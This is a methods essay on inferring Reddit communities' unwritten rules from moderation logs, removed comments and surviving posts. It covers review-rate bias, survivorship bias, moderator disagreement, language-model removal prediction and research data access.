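# Inferring a group's unwritten rules from moderation records and surviving posts

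## How moderation leaves a record and what the record omits

Moderators of online communities enforce standards of conduct mostly by removing posts. Many of these standards are unwritten, and newcomers learn them by reading, posting and occasionally being told off. An outsider, such as a researcher or an engineer building a moderation tool, may try to infer them from the posts that moderators removed and the posts that remain. Both sets of posts are by-products of enforcement, and the way enforcement works leaves gaps in each.

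Most of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site that consists of separately moderated communities called subreddits.

### Norms, written rules and enforcement

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group upholds, whether or not anyone has written it down. A written rule is one that the community publishes, on Reddit usually in a sidebar. *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018) treats the boundary between them as fluid, since moderators sometimes enforce a norm behind the scenes before making it a written rule. It also reports that about half of all subreddits had no explicit rules. Written rules are plentiful elsewhere, and *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann and Weld, 2025) collected 67,545 of them from 5,225 communities. But even a long list can omit some norms. For instance, some groups of subreddits remove comments that only say thanks, which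 few newcomers would guess.

Reddit's moderators are volunteers from the community who can remove or approve posts, lock discussions and ban users. Much of the routine work falls to AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags content matching patterns the moderators set, such as forbidden words or link addresses. Reddit is now moving this kind of enforcement to language models. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) describes a system, trialed in more than 700 communities, that judges whether a post goes against the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose whether the system sends a matching post to them for review, hides it or removes it outright, according to Reddit's announcement as quoted by Social Media Today. When the system removes a post outright, the removal shows how a language model applied a written rule and is only indirect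 evidence of what the moderators would have done.

### What can happen to a post

Some rule-breaking posts are never written. A member who knows that the group dislikes a certain kind of joke doesn't make it, and the data contains no record of that choice. A norm that everyone follows is a passive norm, which produces no removals however firmly the group holds it.

Other posts are stopped while they are still drafts. As a user types, Reddit's Post Guidance feature checks the draft against patterns the moderators have set, and it can block submission. On r/AskReddit, for example, it can block any title that does not end in a question mark. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment on the feature with 97,616 users in 33 subreddits. Users who had it started 5.7 percent fewer posts than the control group and submitted 13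 percent fewer, but had 5.8 percent more posts still up after 72 hours. They also had 34.9 percent fewer AutoModerator removals. Someone who had only the removal log might take that drop for leniency, but both groups were posting in the same subreddits under the same moderators, and the rules were in fact working better.

A filter may remove a post moments after it is submitted, and a moderator may later restore it. For *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) obtained the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits. In one of them, AutoModerator made 0.9 removals for every comment submitted, and human moderators then screened the removed comments and restored the acceptable ones. Moderators have therefore approved most of the comments that survive in that subreddit, which is far from true of Reddit in general.

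Authors also delete their own posts, perhaps because of hostile replies or a typing error, so a deletion is weak evidence about any norm. On Reddit, an outsider can tell these deletions from removals by moderation. Chandrasekharan and colleagues explain that the site replaces a comment's text with "[deleted]" if its author took it down and with "[removed]" if a moderator or moderation bot did.

Human moderators can judge only the posts that come to their attention. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators about the moderation queue, the page where Reddit collects posts that need a decision. Posts enter the queue when a user reports them or when AutoModerator or Reddit's own spam detection flags them. Moderators also find problems while browsing, but in a large community none of them can keep up with everything. Not all of them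 work through the queue in order. One respondent advised new moderators to treat reports like smoke alarms and go first to where several are ringing together. A moderator who follows this advice will get to an insult in a heavily reported thread sooner than the same insult in a quiet thread, where perhaps nobody reports it.

A removed comment leaves a visible stub, but an approved one looks exactly like a comment that no moderator has opened. Li and colleagues could count approvals only because they had the private logs. Across the 126 subreddits, human moderators approved about 2,180 posts and comments a day and removed about 2,300, while bots approved about 220 and removed about 7,200. An outsider who collects only removals therefore misses nearly half of the keep-or-remove decisions that people made, and bots made roughly three-quarters of the removals in that collection.

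Everything left over is unreviewed. In the same logs human moderators took, on average, 0.5 actions per post and 0.06 per comment. Those actions include pinning and labelling, so the share of comments that received an actual verdict from a person is lower still. (A moderator who reads a comment in passing and leaves it alone has arguably made a judgement too, but the log has no entry for it.)

### The probability of removal

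The last few stages fit into one equation. For a post *x* that has reached the site,

P(removed | *x*) = P(reviewed | *x*) × P(removed | *x*, reviewed).

The probability that a post is removed equals the probability that it is reviewed times the probability that it is removed once reviewed. The first factor depends on who reports posts, what the filters flag, and how busy the moderators are. Only the second reflects the group's norm. An outsider who counts removals observes the product of the two, not each factor separately.

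The equation assumes that nobody removes a post without reviewing it. Automatic removals fit if a filter match counts as a review that always ends in removal, though it is often cleaner to analyse them separately. The meaning of the second factor also depends on what *x* contains. Most moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey said they regularly leave the queue to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation decisions. If *x* is just the text of the comment, the second factor is an average over all those circumstances, and moderators can treat two identical comments differently without being inconsistent.

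### A running example

Suppose members of a community post 10,000 comments, and 600 of them break a certain rule. Moderators review 400 of the comments, including 60 that break the rule. They remove 54 of those 60 and, by mistake, 6 of the other 340. These numbers are invented, but a review rate of 4 percent is consistent with the logs that Li and colleagues collected.

| | Break the rule | Keep the rule | Total |
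|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Approved | 6 | 334 | 340 |
| Unreviewed | 540 | 9,060 | 9,600 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Of the moderators' 60 removals, 54 (90 percent) are correct, but those 54 are only 9 percent of the 600 violations. The gap comes almost entirely from the low review rate. A violation has a 10 percent chance of being reviewed and, once reviewed, a 90 percent chance of being removed, so its overall chance of removal is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.

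A lenient community with the same 600 violations could also remove 54 of them, if its moderators reviewed 540 and let 486 stand because they didn't much mind (0.90 × 0.10 is also 0.09). The two communities would then have identical removal counts for violations, although the strict one forbids the behaviour and the lenient one mostly tolerates it. The number of approved violations would distinguish them (6 in the strict community, 486 in the lenient one), but Reddit keeps approvals private. Telling such communities apart without that data requires further assumptions or other data, which a later section discusses.

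The same arithmetic matters for software that learns from removals. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here "violation" and "no violation", usually after training on examples that already carry a label. Researchers commonly grade one by two quantities. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them into a number from 0 to 1:

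F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Because the F1 formula multiplies precision and recall, excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall. Suppose a classifier trained on the example community's removals flags the same 60 comments and no others. A researcher who has only the removal log would calculate an F1 score of 1. Measured against the rule, however, the classifier has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.09, which gives an F1 score of about 0.16.

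### Survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

The surviving posts are another source of evidence, but they have passed through the same moderation process. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that passed a selection while ignoring those that did not. Here, it means inferring a rule from the remaining posts without accounting for how moderation selected them.

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald belonged to Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, which worked for the American military. In the popular story, officers want to armour bombers where the returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines, where there are few, because planes hit in the engine have not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked the sources and found little evidence for the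 dramatic parts. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald, assuming that hits fell evenly over the plane, devised ways to estimate each part's vulnerability. Wallis defined vulnerability as the probability that a hit on the part destroys the plane, in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020).

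*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a posthumous reprint of Wald's memoranda, works through a mission of 400 planes. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The remaining 20 are lost. None of the survivors' 102 hits brings a plane down, so counting only survivors would put the danger of a hit at zero.

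Wald assumes that enemy fire caused every loss and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability *q*. Imagine that the enemy had fired dummy bullets. The planes that really came back with two hits are then a fraction *q*² of those that would have taken two, so dividing their share of the mission, 0.05, by *q*² restores the missing ones. Doing this for every number of hits must account for all the planes that were hit at all, which is 20 percent of the mission:

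0.08/*q* + 0.05/*q*² + 0.01/*q*³ + 0.005/*q*⁴ + 0.005/*q*⁵ = 0.20.

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 percent chance of downing the plane. Wald gets this result without examining any wrecks.

Moderation resembles Wald's problem in that the missing cases carry information. Outsiders have one advantage over Wald, who couldn't inspect the planes that were lost, because they can read the removed posts when a removal log includes the text. But Wald knew how many planes had set out, whereas nobody outside the company knows how many posts were abandoned as drafts.

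The comparison is more seriously wrong about what survival proves. A bomber that lands with holes in its fuselage shows that a plane can survive such hits, but a rule-breaking comment that stays up has usually not been tested, because no moderator judged it. In the running example, 546 of the 9,940 surviving comments break the rule, and moderators never judged 540 of those 546. Those 540 are therefore not evidence that moderators tolerate such comments.

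Wald could also rely on enemy fire to leave a noticeable gap among the surviving planes, but moderators who review 4 percent of comments leave almost none. In the example community, violations make up 6.0 percent of the comments members posted and 5.5 percent of those that remain, so anyone trying to infer the rule from what is missing has a difference of only half a percentage point to detect.

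## Deciding which rule to infer

The running example assumed that we could identify the 600 comments that break a rule. On a real subreddit, which comments break the group's rule depends on what "the group's rule" means. It can mean the rule the moderators have published, the rule their removals follow in practice, the rule they intend to uphold, or the standard members think is right.

All four can differ over a single comment. On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, and a commenter who succeeds can receive a "delta", a cosmetic point. The subreddit's Rule 4 tells users to award a delta when their view has changed, and forbids joke or sarcastic deltas. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) compares a survey of members with the subreddit's private moderation data. Moderators often warn users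 who break Rule 4 but leave the comment up, and one moderator preferred to let users award deltas for whatever reason they liked. Members gave the rule an average of 4.5 out of 5 for support, the joint highest of the subreddit's five rules. But when the researchers showed comments reported under Rule 4 to two members each, both members would have left the comment alone in 180 of 262 cases. Some of those reports were no doubt mistaken. Even so, a joke delta can break the written rule, stay on the site and bother only some moderators, and most members may choose not to apply the rule to it even though they support the rule.

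The warnings also show that moderators can tolerate a post without endorsing it. A moderator who warns the author and leaves the comment up disapproves of it, but not enough to remove it. Even an approved post therefore shows only that a moderator chose not to remove it. A classifier trained on removals and approvals puts a joke the moderator reluctantly allowed in the same class as an excellent argument. That does no harm when predicting removals, but it matters a good deal when learning what the group would like to see more of. Distinguishing tolerated posts from endorsed ones requires a record of milder sanctions, such as warnings and locked replies, or asking the people concerned directly.

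### Written rules

Written rules, where they exist, are the easiest to obtain. In *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) hand-checked 1,000 of the 10,000 subreddits that were most popular in late 2016 and found rules in 523. Their classifier then found rules in 23,752 of the top 100,000, many of which were barely active. Leibmann and Weld studied 5,225 busier communities, because they needed ones whose pages the Internet Archive had copied regularly. The median community in their study had seven rules, and 95 percent had between two and 14.

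Nearly 90 percent of those communities had a rule about what posts may contain, and 72 percent had one about respect for others. A newcomer who reads "Be nice", an example from Leibmann and Weld, learns what the norm is about but very little about where the moderators draw the line. A set of rules lasted 378 days on average before it changed, so anyone comparing removals with written rules needs the text in force on the day of each removal.

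A written rule may not even have started with the group that displays it. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, traced the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Rules spread between communities that shared moderators, and new communities increasingly started with a ready-made set. Once a community had rules it seldom cut back. A line in the sidebar may thus be a template that a moderator brought from elsewhere, or the remains of a quarrel that ended years ago. (Moderators can of course enforce a borrowed rule in earnest. The study followed the adoption of rules, not their enforcement.)

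The written rules also don't settle every case. Researchers often measure agreement between judges with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) asked Arabic-speaking annotators about content that Facebook had censored during the Palestine–Israel conflict. Their kappa was 0.52 when they judged whether posts broke Facebook's written standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion, so the written standards increased agreement but left plenty of disagreement. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two of the researchers looked at posts on which two AI models had reached different decisions under the written policy of Bluesky, another social network. Their kappa was 0.27 when they picked the better decision. These posts were selected to be hard cases,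 but that is where someone inferring a rule most needs an answer. A later section covers whether written rules help a model predict removals.

### The rule as enforced

Inferring the enforced rule from moderators' decisions assumes that moderators would treat the same post alike. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of that assumption so far. The researchers analysed five years of logs from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish them, with 4,272,178 approvals and removals covering about 3.7 million posts and comments. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so the rates may not hold for forums on less contentious subjects, such as gardening. They discarded everything after 30 November 2022, the day of ChatGPT's release, in case language models had changed how people moderate.

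They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took contrary actions on the same item. Disputed cases account for 13.54 percent of all actions. The paper rounds this to one in seven cases, which is too high because each disputed case contains at least two actions. At most about 8 percent of the items can have been in dispute. But the log records a dispute only when a second moderator intervened, so a case that one moderator decided and nobody reviewed counts as undisputed even if others on the team would have disagreed.

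Many of the disputes are about clumsy filters. In disputed cases, bots that acted first removed the item 95 percent of the time, while humans who acted first approved it 69 percent of the time. In 87 percent of disputed sequences, a bot took the first action and a human took the last, and in most of those a human approved the item immediately after the bot removed it. Cases involving a bot account for only 46 percent of disputed actions, so disputes among humans must have involved many more actions each. AutoModerator once removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic, transgender issues, was looking for the letters "tren". That removal doesn't show that any moderator thought the comment broke a rule.

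Human moderators disagree more about some rules than others. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of the disputed cases with a usable stated reason and 5 percent of the undisputed ones, while formatting rules caused little argument. Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 pairs of contrary human decisions for which they knew when both moderators had joined. The moderator who reversed a decision had served 51 days longer, on average, than the one who made it. They interpret this as experts correcting novices, but junior moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones, and 51 days is a small gap among people who may have moderated for years.

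The researchers then asked six language models to approve or remove 24,000 items, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half the items were disputed, and there were equal numbers of approvals and removals. Each model received the text and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The last action in the log counted as the correct answer. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals. Random guessing would score about 0.5, or somewhat less in a column where one outcome dominates.

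| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Disputes among humans were indeed hard for the models, but so were bot decisions that nobody contested. The bot decisions were likely hard because some filters act on an account's age or score, which the text does not reveal. Disputes with a bot were nearly as easy as undisputed human decisions, presumably because many began with an obvious mistake.

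Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically harder and that better models may not be enough. They support this with a second measure,

PVI = log₂ P(outcome | text) − log₂ P(outcome),

which is the number of bits by which reading the text raises the probability of the actual outcome. Human disputes scored low on it too. But the researchers estimated these probabilities with RoBERTa, a much older language model, and neither test included the surrounding thread, which moderators often consult. All six models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and none was its maker's strongest. The results show that the comment and the sidebar were not enough for those models. They leave open how well a current model would do with the whole conversation in front of it.

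### What moderators intend

The "tren" filter enforced something that the moderators who wrote it surely did not intend. To recover their intention, an outsider needs their explanations, or their judgements on cases they have time to consider. Logs contain little of either. Of the 3.7 million items in Alipour and colleagues' data, 594,000 had an interpretable reason attached, and almost 40 percent of the comments were logged because moderators had put an entire thread under review. When a harmless reply is removed along with its thread, the removal gives no evidence about whether the group allows replies of that kind.

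Koshy and colleagues had four of r/ChangeMyView's 19 moderators judge 134 old comments, with two moderators judging each comment. The moderators disagreed with each other 14 percent of the time and with the original decision 26 percent of the time. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked comments with varied histories, so neither figure is a rate for the whole subreddit. Still, 26 percent is a lot of disagreement if each logged decision is supposed to show what the team means.

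Moderators may also intend a rule to change what members think. Rule 3 of r/ChangeMyView, which forbids accusing others of arguing in bad faith, was the least popular of the five. One moderator explained that they had adopted it because so many users did not see such accusations as rude. An analyst who found that members disagreed with removals under Rule 3 might report that the moderators no longer knew what members thought, when they had adopted the rule because of that disagreement.

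### What members think right

Evidence of members' standards has to come from members, and the survey on r/ChangeMyView shows that removals would be a poor substitute. The 798 respondents rated a total of 1,876 reported comments, saying what they would do as moderators and what they thought the real moderators would do. They supported the rules in general, averaging above 4 out of 5 for every rule except Rule 3. But their opinions on particular comments correlated only weakly with the actual decisions, from about 0.15 for Rule 1, which requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view, to 0.45 for Rule 4.

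Members were no better at predicting enforcement. They expected moderators to remove 39 percent of the comments reported under Rule 1, but moderators removed 80 percent. Members' predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own opinions, so they may have assumed that moderators thought as they did. When the researchers showed them the rules and asked which ones applied, the share of comments members flagged came closer to the real removal rate, but their agreement with moderators about which comments to flag barely improved.

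Reported comments are more contentious than most, which probably lowers these correlations. The survey also covers a single community, the only one of the 20 the researchers approached that agreed to everything they asked. Members of that community don't share a single view that could be inferred, since the two members who saw each comment gave different answers in 30 percent of cases. More active members were more likely to support the rules, while members with past removals were less likely to. The survey did not include people who had left in disgust.

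Enforcement may also shape members' standards. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* that users who had read the guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to think the removal of their post was fair. If explanations persuade people, a survey taken after years of moderation partly measures the moderators' influence.

### Last decision, majority or distribution

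Someone who settles on the moderators' rule, as enforced or as intended, still has to decide what to do when moderators differ. The factor P(removed | *x*, reviewed) from the equation for removals is an average over the team:

P(removed | *x*, reviewed) = Σₘ P(*m* | *x*, reviewed) × P(removed | *x*, *m*).

In the sum, *m* is a moderator, the first factor is the probability that *m* decides on the post, and the second is the probability that *m* would remove it. Suppose ten moderators are equally likely to handle an insult, and six of them would remove it. The log will then show a removal 60 percent of the time. A distribution keeps this rate, which a majority label would reduce to "remove".

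The last decision, which Alipour and colleagues used as their label, has the advantage of being already available. It determined what stayed on the site, so it suits a tool that has to predict what will stay up. It also corrects the filters' mistakes wherever a human caught them. But for most comments the last decision is the only one, and it depends on which moderator happened to be working through the queue.

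A majority is more consistent than a single moderator, but it needs several judgements per comment. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks out the cases most worth sending to a panel. In a simulation on comments that five people had rated for toxicity, sending just over 30 percent of them to panels of up to three gave about the same consistency as sending them all. When crowdworkers applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, about 60 percent had to go to panels to achieve this. Panels help least where the team is most evenly split. In the example of the insult, a panel of three moderators drawn at random from the ten would vote to remove it about 67 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the 60 percent for one moderator alone.

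A distribution preserves the disagreement that a majority label discards. Estimating it may not require several judgements per comment if the log identifies the moderators. The model in *Venire* predicts a given rater's decision on a comment, so it can learn from comments that only one person judged. On the rudeness rule, it predicted individual decisions with 73 percent accuracy, but predicted whether raters would split with only 62 percent accuracy, about the same as human raters. The precision and recall reported for the second task imply that raters split on around 39 percent of the comments, so always guessing "no split" would have been about 61 percent accurate.

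Research on annotators gives some further support for modelling people separately: *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites earlier work in which this beat training on the majority vote. But Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, found that such models generally do better on annotators who tend to agree with others. A model of each moderator is therefore likely to be wrong about the dissenting moderator, who is the reason for wanting a distribution. Collecting more of that moderator's decisions may not help, since the models did not perform significantly better on annotators who had supplied more labels.

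Different posts can use different kinds of label. When a human has reversed a bot's decision, the last decision is usually the sensible label, because a bad keyword match doesn't reflect any moderator's opinion. When humans disagree about a post, a distribution over their decisions loses less information, but it requires choosing how to weight each moderator. Weighting moderators by how many posts they handle describes what will probably happen to the next post, while weighting them equally comes closer to the view of the team as a whole.

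## Collecting removed, approved and surviving posts

The data an outsider needs depends on which rule they want to infer. Predicting what will stay up requires only removed and surviving posts. Estimating how strictly a team judges what it reviews also requires approvals, and modelling individual moderators requires a record of who made each decision. Reddit's public pages show which comments survived and which a moderator removed, but not the text of the removed comments, the approvals or which moderator made each decision.

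### Capture and recheck

Anyone who wants the text of a removed comment has to copy it before the removal. Chandrasekharan and colleagues did this from May 2016 to March 2017 with a program that saved comments from Reddit's public stream as they appeared. After 24 hours, the program requested each comment again by its ID and noted those whose text Reddit had replaced with "[removed]". It then used their IDs to find the original text, author and subreddit in the saved copy. They collected 4,605,947 removed comments this way.

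The researchers chose 24 hours because moderators remove most rule-breaking comments within a day. They labeled any comment still up after that as one moderators had left alone, so a comment removed on the second day is mislabeled. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, waited a week before rechecking 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits. Moderators had removed about 1.8 percent of the English comments, with individual subreddits ranging from none to almost 22 percent. A longer wait catches more late removals, but it gives authors more time to delete their comments first.

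A single recheck also misses removals that were later reversed. If AutoModerator removes a comment at noon and a moderator restores it at one o'clock, it looks like any other surviving comment the next day. Checking after an hour, a day, a week and a month would at least approximately date the removals and reveal some of the restorations.

### Cleaning the removals

Many comments are removed for reasons other than what they say. Chandrasekharan and colleagues therefore first discarded 101,502 comments by AutoModerator, which notified users of earlier removals. They then discarded 1,051,623 replies to removed comments, because moderators had told them that replies are often removed along with the parent comment. About 3.45 million removed comments remained, from 41,097 subreddits, most of which had fewer than ten each. They kept only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removals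 each, which left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

Discarding the replies was cautious, but it removed almost 23 percent of the collection. The discarded replies probably included many real violations, since people often answer an insult with another insult. The surviving replies could help recover some of these violations. If a moderator removed a comment and two of its three replies, the survival of the third suggests that the moderator judged the replies individually.

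The size threshold discarded fewer comments but nearly all the communities. The 100 remaining subreddits had 5.76 million subscribers on average, so the collection is of little use for learning rules specific to a small group.

Cleaning the data can also remove evidence of the norm being studied. In *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, a study of moderation logs, Samory (2021) dropped comments shorter than 50 characters to exclude slurs, spam and small talk. The same filter would hide the norm in some subreddits against comments that only say thanks, because a comment like "Thanks, that worked!" has only 20 characters.

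### What capture misses

The 2016 to 2017 stream did not include private subreddits or those that kept their posts out of r/all, Reddit's combined feed. It also could not include drafts that a filter blocked. The same method would miss posts that a Chinese platform reviewed and rejected before publication.

Archives record fast automatic removals without their text. Li and colleagues compared their moderation logs with Pushshift, a large archive of Reddit posts and comments. Of the items AutoModerator had removed, 93 percent appeared in the archive, but only as blank text or "[removed]". Because bots make most removals, the removed items whose text an archive does hold probably overrepresent human decisions. That helps researchers studying human judgement but would mislead those estimating the total effect of moderation.

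Chandrasekharan and colleagues could not collect removed pictures or videos either. In 2021, The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* reported that images in removed posts stayed visible to anyone with a direct link. The links were easy to find because moderators' public comment histories led to the posts they had removed and often gave the reason. One moderator called this "basically an index" and began sending explanations privately instead. Researchers should not download such images in bulk, because moderators had removed some of them for showing apparent minors in sexual content.

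### Deletions by authors

Reddit shows "[removed]" when a moderator takes a post down and "[deleted]" when its author does. *Norm violation in online communities* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2020) used comments from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that had no such markers. The researchers recorded the comments that users posted on 2 December 2019 under questions about Java and Python, and checked until mid-February which ones had vanished. About 9.3 percent were gone within a month and 14 percent, or 3,221 comments, within two. A recheck after 30 days would have missed the third of these losses that came in the second month.

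The researchers classed 84 percent of the vanished comments as no longer needed and nearly all the rest as thanks, apologies or welcomes. They attributed the pattern to a norm against clutter. Stack Overflow does discourage such comments, but users tidying up after themselves would produce the same pattern, for example by deleting a request for clarification once it was answered. Since it isn't known who deleted which comments, moderators could have removed anywhere from none to all 3,221 of them.

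A second collection in the same study narrows the range somewhat. It includes 19,872 comments that a bot had flagged for specific abusive phrases. Moderators are known to have deleted 28 percent of them, commenters deleted 9 percent after a moderator contacted them, and 18 percent stayed up. The other 45 percent disappeared for unknown reasons, so moderators deleted between 28 and 73 percent.

The 9 percent also show that excluding every deletion by an author loses some enforcement. On Reddit, a comment withdrawn by its author after a private warning would carry the same "[deleted]" marker as one withdrawn because of a typo. There is still an ethical reason to exclude author deletions. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019), in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, left them out of a public release of removed comments because using text that authors had chosen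 to withdraw felt different to everyone they consulted.

### Moderation logs

Reddit logs moderators' actions, including approvals, for each subreddit. Each entry gives the action, the moderator, the post or user concerned and sometimes a reason. Only the subreddit's moderators can read the log, and it goes back 90 days. Some teams have published their logs by adding a bot, u/publicmodlogs, as a moderator with read-only permissions. Samory collected more than 4 million actions from these public logs, covering over 400 subreddits and more than two years.

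Teams that publish their logs are unusual. Many do so because they oppose censorship, and Li and colleagues found that their active subreddits often covered niche topics such as cryptocurrency or pornography. To broaden their sample, Li and colleagues wrote to the moderators of 400 randomly chosen subreddits, and 42 teams shared their logs. Logs for the other 84 of their 126 subreddits came from the public bot. The 42 included three communities with over a million subscribers, but only about 10 percent of the teams contacted shared their logs, which could bias the sample considerably. Teams that are proud of their moderation may be more willing to share, for example.

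A log lists only the reviewed posts. To find the unreviewed ones, Samory separately obtained all the comments from the same subreddits, through Reddit and Pushshift, and set aside those that appeared in the logs. The log must cover the whole period, because any gap makes approved posts look unreviewed. Samory also discarded comments on which moderators had taken conflicting actions. This excludes bot errors that humans corrected, but also cases on which moderators disagreed.

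Researchers also need to identify bots, which do not always have "bot" in their names. Li and colleagues inspected accounts that took more than 3,000 actions in a day, while Samory also looked for actions less than a second apart.

Only about 16 percent of the items in Alipour and colleagues' logs had a usable reason. The share may be higher among removals alone, because moderators have less need to explain an approval. Public capture usually provides no reasons, so Ye and colleagues had three annotators guess which rule each of 145 removed comments from one subreddit had broken. The researchers kept 111 comments on which the annotators largely agreed. These labels show which rule an outsider would cite, but the moderator may have had another in mind. The moderators' own discussions might reveal which rule they applied, but the logs do not include them.

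### The EU's database

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to give users a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict something. Online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million of them from eight platforms.

According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, a statement lists the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, a category such as self-harm or fraud, and the type of content. It also records whether the company used automation and includes a free-text explanation of the decision. The database does not contain the content itself, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so researchers can count how often a company cites its rule on nudity but can't see which pictures it considers nude. The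 database also lacks approvals and untouched posts, and none of the fields in the Commission's example identifies a community within a platform.

The free text seldom makes up for the missing content. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work that found most statements mention only a breach of the company's terms. A statement can even leave unclear whether the decision concerned only the company's own rule or also the law. An optional field lets the company say whether content that broke its terms was also illegal, but in a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found only five in which the company had answered no.

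Shopping sites dominate the database's totals, so researchers should select a platform before counting. Kieran Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* puts Google Shopping's product removals at hundreds of millions a month. Downloads cover five years, according to the European Commission's *Explore Data Overview*. Researchers can apply for the underlying content through national regulators under Article 40 of the act.

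### Access to Reddit data in 2026

Capture and recheck is still technically simple, but Reddit's terms now restrict it. As of April 2026, Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires approval before anyone collects data through Reddit's programming interface (API). Academic researchers may keep only what their current project strictly needs, and must rerun their queries on the latest data so that their findings reflect removals and deletions. A method that depends on keeping what moderators removed would seem to need an explicit exception. The policy also forbids training machine-learning models on Reddit data without approval, even for non-commercial purposes, and this would apply to a classifier that predicts removals.

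Moderators cannot grant access on their own. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* bars developers of moderation tools from using their access for anything but moderation, so a team that wants to export a log for research would be wise to ask Reddit as well as the moderators. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure* (2025) notes that studying moderators' actions already requires separate permission from each community.

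Reddit has a small official programme for academics, Reddit for Researchers. OpenMined, Reddit's partner in the programme, mentions dozens of participants in an undated post, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* But in October 2025, Snurb reported in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* that Ari Stillman had said in a conference talk that the programme had failed to materialise. Both accounts could be true if a trial exists that most researchers can't join.

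Approved users of the ordinary API still get an incomplete record. In a June 2023 test, *PETLP* (2025) found that most posts older than about six months were inaccessible. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit* describes two searches for "brexit" that differed only in sort order but returned different numbers of posts, with little overlap.

For older material, researchers still use archives. Pushshift's search service was open until 2023, and monthly files of posts and comments circulate through Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) used these files for posts from 2008, while *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) combined Pushshift with Reddit's API to reach November 2025. The second study excluded removed and deleted posts, as many studies do when moderation is not their subject. Even *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about moderation, lacks the text of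 removed posts, which its compilers could not access. Reddit also says its policy covers everyone who uses its data, so researchers who get a file from elsewhere may still need permission.

The removals that Chandrasekharan and Gilbert released are still valuable, although they are almost ten years old and don't include the reasons for removal. Samory released only identification numbers so that authors could still withdraw their comments, but anyone who now requests a removed comment from Reddit will get "[removed]" instead of the text.

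### What to record

Most of these gaps are impossible to fill afterwards, so a new collection should record the following from the start, as far as its permissions allow:

- the text as first captured, the time of capture and any later edits;
- the identification numbers of the post, its parent and its thread;
- the result and time of every recheck, with "[removed]" and "[deleted]" kept apart;
- every moderation action in order, including approvals and reversals;
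- a pseudonym for whoever took each action, and whether it was a person or a bot;
- the stated reason, word for word, or a note that there was none;
- the community's written rules at the time (a weekly copy is enough, since Ye and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of rules changed in a week);
- any period or type of content that the collection could not cover.

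## Finding out what survival means

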